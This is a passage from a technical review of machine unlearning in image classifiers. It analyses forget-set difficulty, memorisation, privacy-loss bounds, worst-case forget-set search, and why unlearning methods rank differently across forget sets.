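| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method scored lower on the high set than on the low one, which fits the claim that entangled sets are harder. But the original model also scored lower, and because it was unaltered, its drop can't come from damage to neighbouring images. It comes from the high set itself, which the network had memorised more strongly, making the do-nothing gap larger. The Tiny-ImageNet results have the same problem, as the retrained ResNet-18's forget accuracy fell from 92.2% on the low set to 37.8% on the high set.

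The low and medium sets allow a fairer comparison because their mean memorisation scores are closer. Between them, the score fell by 0.127 for SalUn and 0.104 for random labels, but by only 0.016 for the original model. The other methods changed by 0.03 or less, which is within the uncertainty of three runs. This is reasonable evidence that entanglement harms relabelling methods in particular. A stronger test would compare forget sets with equal memorisation and different entanglement.

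In Zhao and colleagues' results, SalUn scored low on the medium and high sets mainly because it over-forgot. Its forget accuracy fell from 88.4% on the low set to 68.0% on the medium set and 40.7% on the high set, far below the retrained model's. Its retained accuracy rose from 91.4% to 96.2% and then almost 100%. This does not fit their suggestion that teaching a network a wrong label for one image makes it mislabel close neighbours in the retained set, which would lower retained accuracy. With random labels, retained accuracy did fall, but only from 95.4% to 91.9%.

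The gradient measure in *How Hard Can It Be?* also describes overlap, and it can capture conflicts that a comparison of average features would miss. The paper found that this measure rose during unlearning, and suggests that steps that help both forgetting and retention become rarer as unlearning proceeds. If so, an entanglement score from the original model describes only the start of unlearning.

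### Privacy losses: a limit on one image's effect

The memorisation score covers one kind of change, in how often networks label an image correctly. The privacy loss of Sepahvand and colleagues limits the change in the network as a whole. They measure that change by the Rényi divergence between the distributions of weights with and without the image. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a setting $\alpha > 1$,

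$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For training with added random noise, the privacy loss $P(x, \alpha)$ of an image $x$ satisfies

$$D_\alpha\bigl(A(D) \,\|\, A(D \setminus x)\bigr) \le P(x, \alpha)$$

The privacy loss is a sum over training steps, and each step's contribution depends on the size of the image's gradient. In the simplest case, there is a single step, the image shifts the weights by a distance $g$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence is then $\alpha g^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so doubling the size of the gradient quadruples the divergence. The full formula also accounts for the chance that the image is missing from the batch.

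An image with a very small privacy loss can't have a high memorisation score, because if the two distributions of weights are almost the same, so are the labels the networks give. A large privacy loss doesn't imply a high score, since it only sets an upper limit on the image's effect, and the actual effect may be much smaller.

Sepahvand and colleagues found that privacy losses correlated strongly with average confidence, which supports Zhao and colleagues' choice of substitute. But the two rankings had different images at the top. The team compared the top 600, 1,000 and 2,000 images by privacy loss with the top images by average confidence, by average gradient size, and by the size of the network's errors midway through training. At every forget-set size, the images with the highest privacy losses took longest to unlearn, whether the target was the retrained model's forget accuracy or its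 attack score.

This makes privacy loss a good way to build a demanding test for fine-tuning, the method used in the comparison. The same images may not be the hardest for SCRUB or SalUn. Privacy loss was also compared with substitutes for the memorisation score that take less compute, rather than with the score itself.

The theory has two limitations. Ordinary training adds no noise, so Sepahvand and colleagues had to assume a small amount in their calculation. The resulting ranking hardly changed between assumed noise levels of 0.001 and 0.0005, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but between 0.01 and 0.001 the correlation was only 0.70. The theorem also covers only single images. When they calculated limits for whole forget sets, the values were almost the same for sets known to take different numbers of steps to unlearn. They therefore used the average of the individual privacy losses, which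 predicts unlearning time well but is unproven. For sets of 10,000 images, even this average separated easy sets from hard ones less well.

### Unlearning one image at a time

Rizwan and colleagues unlearn images one at a time to avoid averaging over them. They test gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers and handwritten digits. Their success score combines the fall in the network's confidence on the deleted image with the effect on its predictions for test images. They then check whether six possible signs that an image is hard to unlearn correlate with this score.

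Four of them do for most methods:

- the loss of accuracy on other images
- the distance that the weights move
- the number of unlearning steps
- the result of a membership inference attack

An image's distance from the nearest class boundary and its similarity to the remaining data showed no clear relation with success.

The strongest of these results, a rank correlation of 0.998 between success and test accuracy for NegGrad+ on the house numbers, is close to automatic. The success score includes the change in test predictions, which had a correlation of −0.9999 with the score, so success in this case almost entirely measured how little NegGrad+ damaged the rest of the network. The pattern also did not hold for SalUn, whose success on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.33 with test accuracy.

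The absence of any link with similarity does not necessarily contradict the work on entanglement, because the two define success differently. Rizwan and colleagues want the network to change its answer for the deleted image, even if a retrained network would still recognise it. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether similarity makes it harder to match a retrained model. Their objection that memorisation depends on the unlearning algorithm does not apply to Feldman's score, which compares only trained networks, without any unlearning.

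All four signs are known only after unlearning, as Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge. A more recent measure, from *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026), has the same limitation because it requires two networks that have already undergone unlearning. Cheng and Amiri look for a path between the two through the space of weights, along which the network keeps its performance on the retained set without recovering the forget set. They find that the smoothness of this path correlates with the difficulty of unlearning.

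### Are memorised images easier to unlearn?

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) conclude that the more a network memorises, the more easily it forgets, which appears to be the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. Chang and Khanna study a method that lowers the loss on the retained set while raising it on the forget set, starting from a trained network at a low point of the loss.

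Each training image contributes to the curvature of the loss around the network's starting point. Chang and Khanna use the term "coherence" for how closely the curvatures of different images align. When the curvatures of the forget set and the retained set align, the upward and downward steps tend to cancel out, and the network stays near its starting point. When they don't align, random differences between batches can build up until the weights move away. Chang and Khanna count unlearning as successful if the weights move away and as failed if they stay.

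To connect this with memorisation, they imagine images that combine a signal shared by the whole class with noise unique to each image. For a signal $\mu$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

When the signal-to-noise ratio is low, a network can fit the training set only by memorising the noise. Random noise patterns in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the images' curvatures do not align, and the network moves away more easily.

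The mathematics gives this argument only modest support. Chang and Khanna estimate coherence by dividing one upper limit by another, which does not put a limit on coherence itself. The estimate for a very strong signal exceeds the estimate for a very weak one by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2\sqrt{ab}}{a + b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the retained and forget sets in the calculation. This factor can never be more than 2.

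The first experiment used 50 artificial examples and a small two-layer network, with half the examples in the forget set. After 90 unlearning steps, the loss on the forget set was highest in the settings where the network had a low training loss but a high test error, a sign of memorisation. The second experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images in the forget set and different amounts of random noise added to the images. After 400 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.44 (standard deviation 1.56) with a noise variance of 0.1, 2.39 (1.28) with 0.3 and 5.51 (1.87) with 0.5. Given these standard deviations, only the noisiest setting stands out clearly.

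A fast rise in forget loss does not show that unlearning succeeded. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The loss of 5.51 is far higher, so the network had become confidently wrong about many of the images. This may be severe over-forgetting, but we can't tell without a retrained model. Moving away from the starting point is also a doubtful sign of success, because a network that lost all its abilities would move away too.

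Zhao and colleagues compare more and less memorised images within one network, whereas Chang and Khanna compare networks trained on noisier and cleaner versions of a whole dataset. Adding noise to every image changes the retained set as well, and probably the accuracy a retrained model would reach on the forget set.

Zhao and colleagues' results agree with Chang and Khanna's on the narrower point that memorised images are easier to make a network misclassify. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered forget accuracy by less than one point for the low-memorisation set and by 54 points for the high-memorisation set. But the retrained model's accuracy on the high-memorisation set was another 22 points lower, so these images were harder to forget when forgetting is measured by how closely the network matches the retrained model.

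Both can be true because forget accuracy can fall faster for a memorised set but have further to fall. Suppose it falls by ten points per epoch for a memorised set and by one point per epoch for a typical set. If the memorised set starts 77 points above the retrained model, it needs more than seven epochs to come within five points of it. The typical set, with a gap of 0.3 points, is within that range before unlearning starts. Sepahvand and colleagues measured the time to reach the retrained model, so their finding that images with high privacy losses take longer is compatible with a faster fall at each step.

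Chang and Khanna's explanation may still be right about side effects. If memorised images affect the weights in directions that other images hardly affect, a method should be able to remove them with little damage to the retained set. Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed. After SCRUB, retained accuracy was at least 99.9% for all three CIFAR-10 memorisation sets, but after NegGrad+ it was 99.9% for the low set and 94.9% for the high set. The NegGrad+ result counts against the explanation because the method combines the same upward and downward steps that Chang and Khanna analyse, although it also had much more to remove from the high set.

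## Searching for the worst-case forget set by optimisation

Fan and colleagues search the training set for images that are hard to forget, meaning that a network still classifies them correctly after an attempt to unlearn them. They call the result the worst-case forget set. Unlike low-loss selection and memorisation scores, this search does not start from a guess about what makes an image hard to forget.

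### Two nested problems

Each of the $N$ training images gets a variable $w_i$, which is 1 if the image is in the forget set and 0 otherwise. For a forget set of $m$ images, the variables add up to $m$. Nobody could try every combination, because the number of ways to choose 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has about 7,000 digits.

The search therefore solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem unlearns a given forget set. If $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $z_i$, the unlearned weights are

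$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[(1 - w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\bigr]$$

This lowers the loss on retained images and raises it on the forget set, as NegGrad+ does. The outer problem then chooses the forget set:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = m$$

The inner optimisation raises the loss on the forget set, and the outer optimisation selects the set whose loss stays lowest despite this. A cat image mislabelled as "dog" would soon drop out of such a set, because nothing in the retained set supports its label and its loss rises easily. An ordinary cat image would probably stay in, because training on thousands of similar images keeps lowering its loss.

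The last term, with $\gamma = 0.0001$, is meant to stabilise the search. Fan and colleagues also say it encourages the search to concentrate on few images. It should do the opposite, since numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, but with $\gamma$ this small it probably makes little difference.

### Why sign-based steps avoid second derivatives

Gradient methods need variables that can change by small amounts, so during the search each $w_i$ can take any value from 0 to 1. At the end, the $m$ images with the highest values become the forget set.

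Writing $f$ for the outer objective, its slope has two parts:

$$\frac{df}{dw} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \left(\frac{d\theta_u}{dw}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

The first part holds the unlearned network fixed. The second accounts for how the network's weights would change if the forget set changed, and it takes more computation. The weights come from many training steps, each of which uses a gradient of the loss. Finding how those steps depend on $w$ means differentiating the gradients again, which gives second derivatives for millions of weights at every step.

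Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient in the inner problem:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\theta \ell_{MU}(\theta_{j-1}; w)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_{MU}$ is the inner objective and $\beta$ is the step size. Every weight moves up or down by exactly $\beta$, however large its gradient is. Suppose that a tiny change in $w$ raises one weight's gradient from 0.30 to 0.31. An ordinary step would become slightly longer, but a sign step stays the same. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero itself, so

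$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dw} = \frac{d\theta_{j-1}}{dw} = \dots = \frac{d\theta_0}{dw} = 0$$

The final equality holds because the inner problem starts from random weights $\theta_0$, which do not depend on the forget set. The expensive part of the slope disappears, and what remains for each image is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i$$

which is almost exactly the image's loss after unlearning. Each outer step lowers every $w_i$ in proportion to this slope. It then shifts all the values by the same amount and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so that they again add up to $m$. Images with a low loss gain weight at the expense of images with a high one.

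The forget set can still affect the network when the derivative is zero, because a larger change in $w$ will flip some of the signs. The search accounts for this only by solving the inner problem again after each outer step. In practice, it repeatedly unlearns the current set, ranks the images by loss and moves the set towards those with the lowest loss. The published settings are 20 outer steps with ten epochs of inner training each, for a total of 200 epochs, slightly more than the 182 that Fan and colleagues use to retrain one network.

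### Retraining without the chosen images

To check the result, Fan and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the chosen images and compared it with networks retrained without random sets of the same size. The table gives averages over ten trials. The attack column shows the share of the forget set that a simple membership inference attack labels as unseen.

| Share removed | Error on forget set, random (%) | Error on forget set, worst-case (%) | Labelled unseen, random (%) | Labelled unseen, worst-case (%) | Test accuracy, random (%) | Test accuracy, worst-case (%) |
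| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.85 | 0.00 | 12.89 | 0.00 | 93.17 | 93.45 |
| 5% | 5.92 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 0.02 | 94.51 | 94.67 |
| 10% | 5.28 | 0.00 | 12.86 | 0.00 | 94.38 | 94.66 |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.00 | 14.34 | 0.03 | 94.04 | 94.60 |

With 20% of the training images removed, the networks correctly classified all 10,000 images in the forget set, although they had not trained on any of them. The attack mistook nearly all of these images for training data because the networks classified them confidently. A score near zero on this forget set is therefore also the correct result for an unlearned model.

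The search is much better at finding images that a retrained model still classifies correctly than low-loss selection is in MUBox, where the retrained model misclassified 6.9% of the chosen images. The optimisation may not be necessary, however. Zhao and colleagues got a retrained error of 0.3% by taking the images with the lowest memorisation scores. Selecting images by the model's average confidence during training might find many of the same images without a search.

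The gap between random and worst-case forget sets is larger on datasets where networks make more mistakes. With 10% of the images removed, the retrained model's error on the forget set was 25.06% for a random set and 0.13% for the worst-case set on CIFAR-100, and 36.40% and 0.78% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Forget sets chosen with one network also work on others. Fan and colleagues chose sets using one of four networks (two ResNets and two VGGs, an older design) and retrained a different one without the chosen images. Its error on those images stayed well below the error for a random forget set. When they replaced the inner problem with unlearning by random labels, the retrained model's error on the chosen set was still only 0.02%. These images seem to be easy to classify unseen mostly because of the dataset, rather than because of one network or unlearning method.

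Fan and colleagues enlarged the worst-case forget set to 34% of CIFAR-10, or 17,000 images, before the retrained model began to make mistakes on it. They also mixed worst-case and random images in a set of this size, and found that the error fell as the share of worst-case images rose. This second result adds little, because the error on a mixture is an average over its two parts and would fall even if the two kinds of image had no effect on each other.

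### The chosen images are redundant

A network can correctly classify 17,000 images it has never seen only if it can learn enough from the other 33,000. More generally, Georgiev, Park and colleagues note that a model may do just as well on deleted data after correct unlearning if it can generalise from similar data that remain.

If the worst-case set is redundant, the rest of the training set should be a coreset, a part of a dataset that is enough to train a good model. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on the remaining images and comparing them with networks trained on coresets chosen by two established rankings, EL2N and GraNd, which keep the images with the largest prediction errors or gradients early in training. Test accuracy was about the same. On CIFAR-100, removing the worst-case 5% or 10% gave higher test accuracy than training on the full training set.

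The test accuracies fit this explanation but are not strong evidence for it. When 10% of CIFAR-10 is removed, removing the worst-case set lowers test accuracy by 0.28 points less than removing a random set. Other differences between runs can be larger, since the networks retrained on 99% of the images did worse than those retrained on 80%. The zero error on the deleted images is better evidence that the network did not need them.

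One experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a network to classify hair as blond or not blond. Most people with blond hair in this dataset are women, so a network can learn to associate the two. When Fan and colleagues searched for the worst-case 10%, a large part of the chosen set consisted of blond women. Another picture of a blond woman can be redundant because many others show the same association, whereas a picture of a blond man goes against it. A random draw would also contain some blond women, so how striking the result is depends on how common they are in the training set.

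### Testing the name "worst case"

Fan and colleagues next ran nine unlearning methods on random and worst-case sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They scored each method by its average gap to retraining, which is the mean absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models on four measures: error on the forget set, the share of the forget set that the attack labels as unseen, accuracy on the retained data and test accuracy. They also reversed the outer objective to find an "easiest-case" set, whose loss is as high as possible after unlearning. The retrained model misclassified 43.18% of this set.

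The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. Fine-tuning and the last five methods in the table change the whole network or a large part of it. Fan and colleagues give no easiest-case result for SCRUB.

| Method | Random set | Worst-case set | Easiest-case set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| Resetting and retraining the last layer | 4.04 | 3.28 | 21.90 |
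| ℓ1-sparsity | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | – |
| Random labels | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |
| Boundary-E | 4.28 | 34.70 | 17.77 |
| Boundary-S | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |

All five methods that do not relabel images came closer to retraining on the worst-case set than on a random one. The closest was fine-tuning the last layer, which hardly unlearns anything. On random sets, the fine-tuned network misclassified only 0.02% of the images it was meant to forget, so it is a reasonable substitute for a baseline that does no unlearning. On the worst-case set it was just 0.08 points from retraining, so by these four measures there was almost nothing to unlearn. On the easiest-case set, the same method had the largest gap of all.

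Much of SCRUB's improvement from 9.91 to 0.82 probably comes from the random sets, where at least one of its networks seems to have collapsed. On the worst-case sets, the standard deviation of its test accuracy was only 0.30 points.

The gap does not always shrink. When the forget set was 1% of the training set, the gap grew from 3.67 to 4.36 points for fine-tuning and from 1.66 to 3.62 for ℓ1-sparsity. Both methods matched the retrained model almost perfectly on the forget set, but the gap grew because they lost accuracy on retained and test images.

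The relabelling methods' results were further from those of retraining on worst-case forget sets than on random ones, because these methods teach wrong labels for images that the retained set teaches the network to classify correctly. For SalUn, however, about 98% of the total gap comes from the membership inference attack, which labelled 96.43% of the worst-case set as unseen, although SalUn's network still classified 99% of that set correctly. SalUn's average gap over the three accuracy measures shrinks from 1.4 points on random sets to 0.5 on worst-case ones, while the same average for random labelling hardly changes. The boundary methods did worse on every measure, and their test accuracy fell to 75.41% and 72.07%.

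Fan and colleagues say that the relabelling methods give a false sense of effectiveness here, and their results support this. A tester who took a high attack score as proof of forgetting would rank random labels and SalUn highest, even though the correct score is zero.

The name "worst case" is harder to defend, because even a network retrained without these images recognises them. Fan and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider whether retraining is the right definition of exact unlearning. It is simpler to keep the definition and conclude that removing these images should change very little.

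Under that definition, the names are misleading for most purposes. All eight methods with an easiest-case result were further from retraining on that set than on a random one. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that current methods are not good enough even for the easiest images. But the images are "easiest" only because a network trained without them gets so many wrong, and for the same reason an unlearning method has to change a lot. Li and colleagues' "best case", the highest-loss images, has the same problem.

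The two searched sets are most useful for detecting opposite failures. Any visible change in how the network treats the worst-case images is likely to be over-forgetting, while the easiest-case set makes it easy to detect a method that changes too little. Neither search looks directly for the set on which a given method ends up furthest from retraining. That would require a retrained model for every forget set considered, so 20 outer steps would take 20 retraining runs.

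A small gap on the worst-case set is also weak evidence of privacy, because these experiments used only a simple attack. A stronger attack such as U-LiRA might still find traces of the deleted images in a network that had not been modified to remove them.

### Worst-case classes on ImageNet

The same search can choose classes if each $w_i$ stands for a class and both objectives use the average loss over that class's images. Fan and colleagues selected 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes this way and retrained a ResNet-18. Its error on the forget set was 45.92%, compared with 72.92% for randomly chosen classes.

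The retrained model correctly classified 54% of the images from the worst-case classes and 27% of those from random classes. These figures are puzzling at first, because retrained models score zero on classes that are entirely missing from their training data.

The appendix to their paper explains that they removed only 90% of the images in each selected class so that the network would not lose the class's output altogether. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,300 training images, which leaves about 130 to learn from. The experiment is therefore a severe form of partial-class forgetting across 100 classes at once. If whole classes were removed, the retrained model would misclassify every forgotten image whichever classes the search chose, so the search would have little to optimise.

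The selected classes were mainly animals and insects. The network's predictions on them had lower entropy than on other classes, meaning that the probability was concentrated on fewer labels. In a two-dimensional map of the network's features, the selected classes lay mostly at the edges. Such maps can distort distances, but the pattern makes sense. A network may need hundreds of examples to separate two similar breeds of dog, whereas it should be able to learn a class that looks unlike all the others from just a few, which makes the rest of that class's examples redundant.

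Fan and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on these classes. The average gap to retraining was 3.39 points for fine-tuning, 3.64 for ℓ1-sparsity and 26.00 for random labels. Random labels raised the error on the forget set to 99.89%, more than twice the retrained model's, and lowered test accuracy from 66.68% to 44.04%. Fan and colleagues do not give the methods' results for random classes, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning came closer to retraining on the worst-case classes than on random ones.

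### Later adversarial forget sets

Later papers often cite these results as proof that the choice of forget set matters, but few repeat the search. Cheng and Amiri, for example, list adversarial sets alongside memorised and overlapping ones as kinds of challenging forget set, but use other splits in their own test of difficulty. Some authors have followed Fan and colleagues' suggestion to unlearn images in order of difficulty. *CUFG* (2025) sorts the forget set by the original model's confidence, divides it into groups and unlearns the easier groups first.

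Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, compare random, class-specific and "adversarial" deletion, each covering 10% of the data. Their adversarial set comes from a single ranking of the training images by the original model, with no unlearning involved. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on image $i$ and $\bar{g}$ is the average over the whole training set, the score is

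$$s_i = g_i \cdot \bar{g}$$

and the images with the highest scores form the forget set. An image that the network classifies with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, so it can't score highly. The rule therefore tends to avoid the redundant images that Fan and colleagues look for. A second experiment on CIFAR-10 compares this rule with three others, which choose images with a high loss, a large gradient or nearly equal probabilities for the top two labels. High-loss images, the "best case" in MUBox, are thus "adversarial" here.

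Partohaghighi and colleagues measure how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one by summing the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each forget-set image and reporting the largest sum. For every method, this distance was smallest for random deletion, larger for class-specific deletion and largest for adversarial deletion. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.301 to 0.398 to 0.521 for SalUn, and from 0.342 to 0.456 to 0.598 for SCRUB.

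There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution:

- The retrained model has a distance of 0.112 to 0.151 from itself on CIFAR-10, which should be zero by definition.
- For what appears to be the same adversarial deletion, SalUn's distance is 0.521 in one table and 0.163 in another, and the retrained model's accuracy is 74.25% in one and 67.91% in the other.
- The distance can be as high as 2, and one image on which the two networks confidently disagree is enough to bring it close to that. A maximum of 0.3 over 5,000 images is hard to believe for networks whose test accuracies differ by more than 13 points.

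The ordering agrees with the idea that influential images leave more to unlearn, but the experiment is weak support for it.

An attacker can also optimise a forget set to cause damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, altered the pixels of 10 to 100 images so that a request to unlearn them would severely reduce the network's accuracy on other images. The altered images had never been in the training set. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as low as 3.6%. Their strongest attack computes the second derivatives that Fan and colleagues avoid. This is practical because unlearning so few images takes only one training step, whereas the inner problem in the worst-case search takes ten epochs.

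*Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for medical images, uses "hard" in the retraining sense. It studies networks that several hospitals train together without pooling their scans, and tests what happens when one hospital withdraws. On tasks where the network generalises across hospitals, removing one hospital's contribution barely changes accuracy, so the only thing left to erase is evidence that its scans were used. *Lethe* concludes that a benchmark needs hard-to-forget cases to tell methods apart. It proposes judging difficulty partly by whether a hospital's scans were the only source of a class, and therefore not redundant.

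## Why the ranking of methods changes with the forget set

No unlearning method in MUBox came closest to retraining on all five forget sets, and some moved from one end of the ranking to the other. The table compares six of the methods with the do-nothing baseline. Each cell gives the gap in forget accuracy between the method and retraining, in percentage points, with test accuracy (%) in parentheses. Boundary-S (boundary shrinking) moves forget-set images into a neighbouring class.

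| Model | Whole class | Part of a class | Random subset | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (do nothing) | +100.0 (93.2) | +6.6 (93.2) | +9.9 (93.2) | +6.9 (93.2) | +32.7 (93.2) |
| Retrained | 0.0 (84.2) | 0.0 (93.0) | 0.0 (92.9) | 0.0 (92.8) | 0.0 (92.8) |
| SalUn | +3.5 (84.3) | +6.6 (93.1) | +8.5 (92.6) | +6.9 (92.8) | +8.6 (92.2) |
| SCRUB | 0.0 (83.6) | +6.6 (92.9) | +9.9 (93.3) | +6.9 (93.0) | +31.9 (93.1) |
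| SSD | 0.0 (83.8) | −93.4 (82.4) | −38.1 (50.1) | −26.9 (82.0) | −26.7 (65.4) |
| ℓ1-sparsity | +97.0 (91.8) | +6.6 (92.7) | +9.9 (92.8) | +6.9 (92.9) | +30.2 (92.7) |
| PGU | +85.1 (90.7) | −1.6 (91.5) | +4.6 (92.8) | +6.9 (92.5) | +25.8 (92.9) |
| Boundary-S | +21.8 (83.1) | −70.9 (82.8) | +9.9 (93.2) | −8.6 (86.1) | +30.8 (92.7) |

SCRUB matches the retrained model when the forget set is a whole class, but on a random subset it is as far from the retrained model as the unchanged original model is. PGU ranks fifth of the six methods on a whole class and first on both part of a class and a random subset. On the lowest-loss images, none of the six methods does better than the original model.

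On the highest-loss images, SalUn comes closest to the retrained model, closing about three quarters of the gap between the original and retrained models while losing little test accuracy. If the retrained model's forget accuracy on these images is 38.2%, as one attack score implies, SSD would be closest, but its network has lost more than a quarter of its test accuracy. SalUn would still be the closest of the methods that lose little test accuracy.

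### The target moves more than some methods do

The retrained model's forget accuracy is 0% for the whole class, 67.3% for the highest-loss images and between 90% and 94% for the other three sets. PGU's is between 85% and 100% on all five, much like that of a method that always left forget accuracy at 92%. Such a method would be within two points of retraining on three of the sets, but 25 points too high on the highest-loss images and 92 too high on the whole class. PGU's good result on part of a class is therefore weak evidence that it adapts to the forget set.

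The same is true of ℓ1-sparsity, which never brings forget accuracy below 97%. The forget accuracies of SalUn and SCRUB vary much more, so their changes in rank must be due partly to how they work.

### Why relabelling suits some images and not others

SalUn and random labelling train the network on wrong labels for the forget set. The effect on an image depends on the retained images that resemble it. Suppose a network cannot tell apart $n$ retained images with label A and $m$ similar forget-set images, so it gives them all the same probabilities. In the version of random labelling that Cadet and colleagues tested, the program draws new labels for the forget set in every epoch, with equal chances for all $K$ classes. The average loss on these images is then lowest when the probability of A is

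$$p_A = \frac{n + m/K}{n + m}$$

If the forget set is a whole class, $n$ is zero and $p_A$ is $1/K$, or 10% on CIFAR-10, so the retained data doesn't favour the old label. If the forget set is a random 2% of the training set, an ordinary image has about 49 retained counterparts for each deleted one. $p_A$ is then about 98%, and the network still classifies the image correctly, as a retrained one would. A picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" has retained neighbours labelled "cat", so the network should classify it as a cat after unlearning.

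In this simplified case, relabelling gives roughly the right answer for all three kinds of image. But a network large enough to memorise its training images can also memorise wrong labels for them. The longer or faster it trains on these labels, the more ordinary images it learns to misclassify, even though a retrained model would get them right.

MUBox's results for SalUn look like an early stage of this. After SalUn unlearned part of a class, the network still classified all 1,000 deleted airplanes correctly, but the confidence-based attack labelled 99.3% of them as unseen, compared with 13.7% for the retrained model. For the lowest-loss images, the attack labelled 53.2% as unseen after SalUn and 12.1% for the retrained model. SalUn had therefore over-forgotten these images when measured by confidence, even though accuracy suggested it had forgotten nothing. Fan and colleagues found the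 same pattern on their worst-case sets.

Forget accuracy also shows the over-forgetting in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhao and colleagues. SalUn's forget accuracy was 81% on images with low memorisation scores, compared with almost 100% for the retrained model. It was 51% on the middle set, compared with 74%, and 32% on the most memorised images, compared with 23%. Random labelling was 37 points too low on the middle set but came within a point of retraining on the most memorised images, where wrong labels do the least harm because the retrained model usually misclassifies those images anyway.

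This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. SalUn matched the retrained model on the low-memorisation set, but it forgot too little of the most memorised images, with a forget accuracy of 34% compared with 3% for retraining. Relabelling therefore does not suit memorised images on every dataset, even though SalUn came close to retraining on them in CIFAR-10.

Relabelling may also harm retained images. On the most entangled CIFAR-10 set, random labelling caused about 3,400 new errors among the 42,000 retained images, which is more errors than there were images in the forget set (3,000). SalUn, which changes only selected weights, caused about 14. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the errors fell on close neighbours of the forget-set images. These totals do not show where the errors fell, so comparing error rates by distance from the nearest forget-set image would be a better test.

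### Why dampening works for a class and fails for a mixture

SSD shrinks a weight if its importance for the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance for the full training set. If the forget set is a share $s$ of the training set, then

$$I_i(D) = s\,I_i(D_f) + (1-s)\,I_i(D_r) \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{I_i(D_f)}{I_i(D)} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

When the forget set is one of ten equally sized classes, the ratio can reach 10, but only for weights that matter almost exclusively to that class. Shrinking those weights removes the whole class and little else, even when only part of the class should be forgotten.

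Each weight has nearly the same average importance on a random subset as on the full training set, so the ratio is close to 1 for every weight. Any weights that exceed the threshold do so largely by chance, for instance because the subset includes a few images with very large gradients. Every class may need those weights, so SSD should either change almost nothing or damage the whole network.

SSD has damaged test accuracy in some experiments and forgotten too little in others. In MUBox, test accuracy fell to 50.1% after SSD unlearned a random 2% of CIFAR-10. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) removed a random 10% and found that SSD forgot too little. The average of a larger random sample tends to be closer to that of the full dataset, which could explain part of the difference, and the settings may explain the rest. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), SSD erased the forget set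 aggressively and test accuracy fell below 90%.

The rule predicts widespread damage for the highest-loss images. These 1,000 images are 2% of the training set but probably account for most of the total squared gradient, so the ratio could approach 50 even for weights that every class uses. Test accuracy did fall, to 65.4%. The lowest-loss images have gradients close to zero, so SSD should leave the network almost unchanged, yet test accuracy fell to 82.0%. Li and colleagues describe SSD as sensitive to its settings, and the settings or the implementation may be responsible.

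Boundary-S also behaves very differently on a single class and on a random subset. When all the forget-set images are airplanes, each one pushes the border of the airplane class inwards, and the classifier forgets most of the class. In a random subset, some airplanes and some ships push the border between their classes in opposite directions. These pushes probably cancel out, which would explain why forget accuracy stayed at 100%.

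### Why fine-tuning often changes so little

ℓ1-sparsity fine-tunes the network on the retained set and adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The original model in MUBox already classifies every retained image correctly, usually with high confidence, so the gradients are tiny and fine-tuning has little effect, even when the forget set is a whole class. Leaving a network almost unchanged is correct only when a retrained model would behave almost the same way, as it does for images that the network has hardly memorised.

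SCRUB also fine-tunes on the retained set, but it pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's. When the forget set is a whole class, no retained image has that label, so nothing counteracts the push. When it is a random subset, dozens of retained images of the same class counteract the push on each deleted image. In MUBox, they seem to have cancelled it completely, since the confidence-based attack labelled 0.5% of the images as unseen after SCRUB, compared with 0.4% before.

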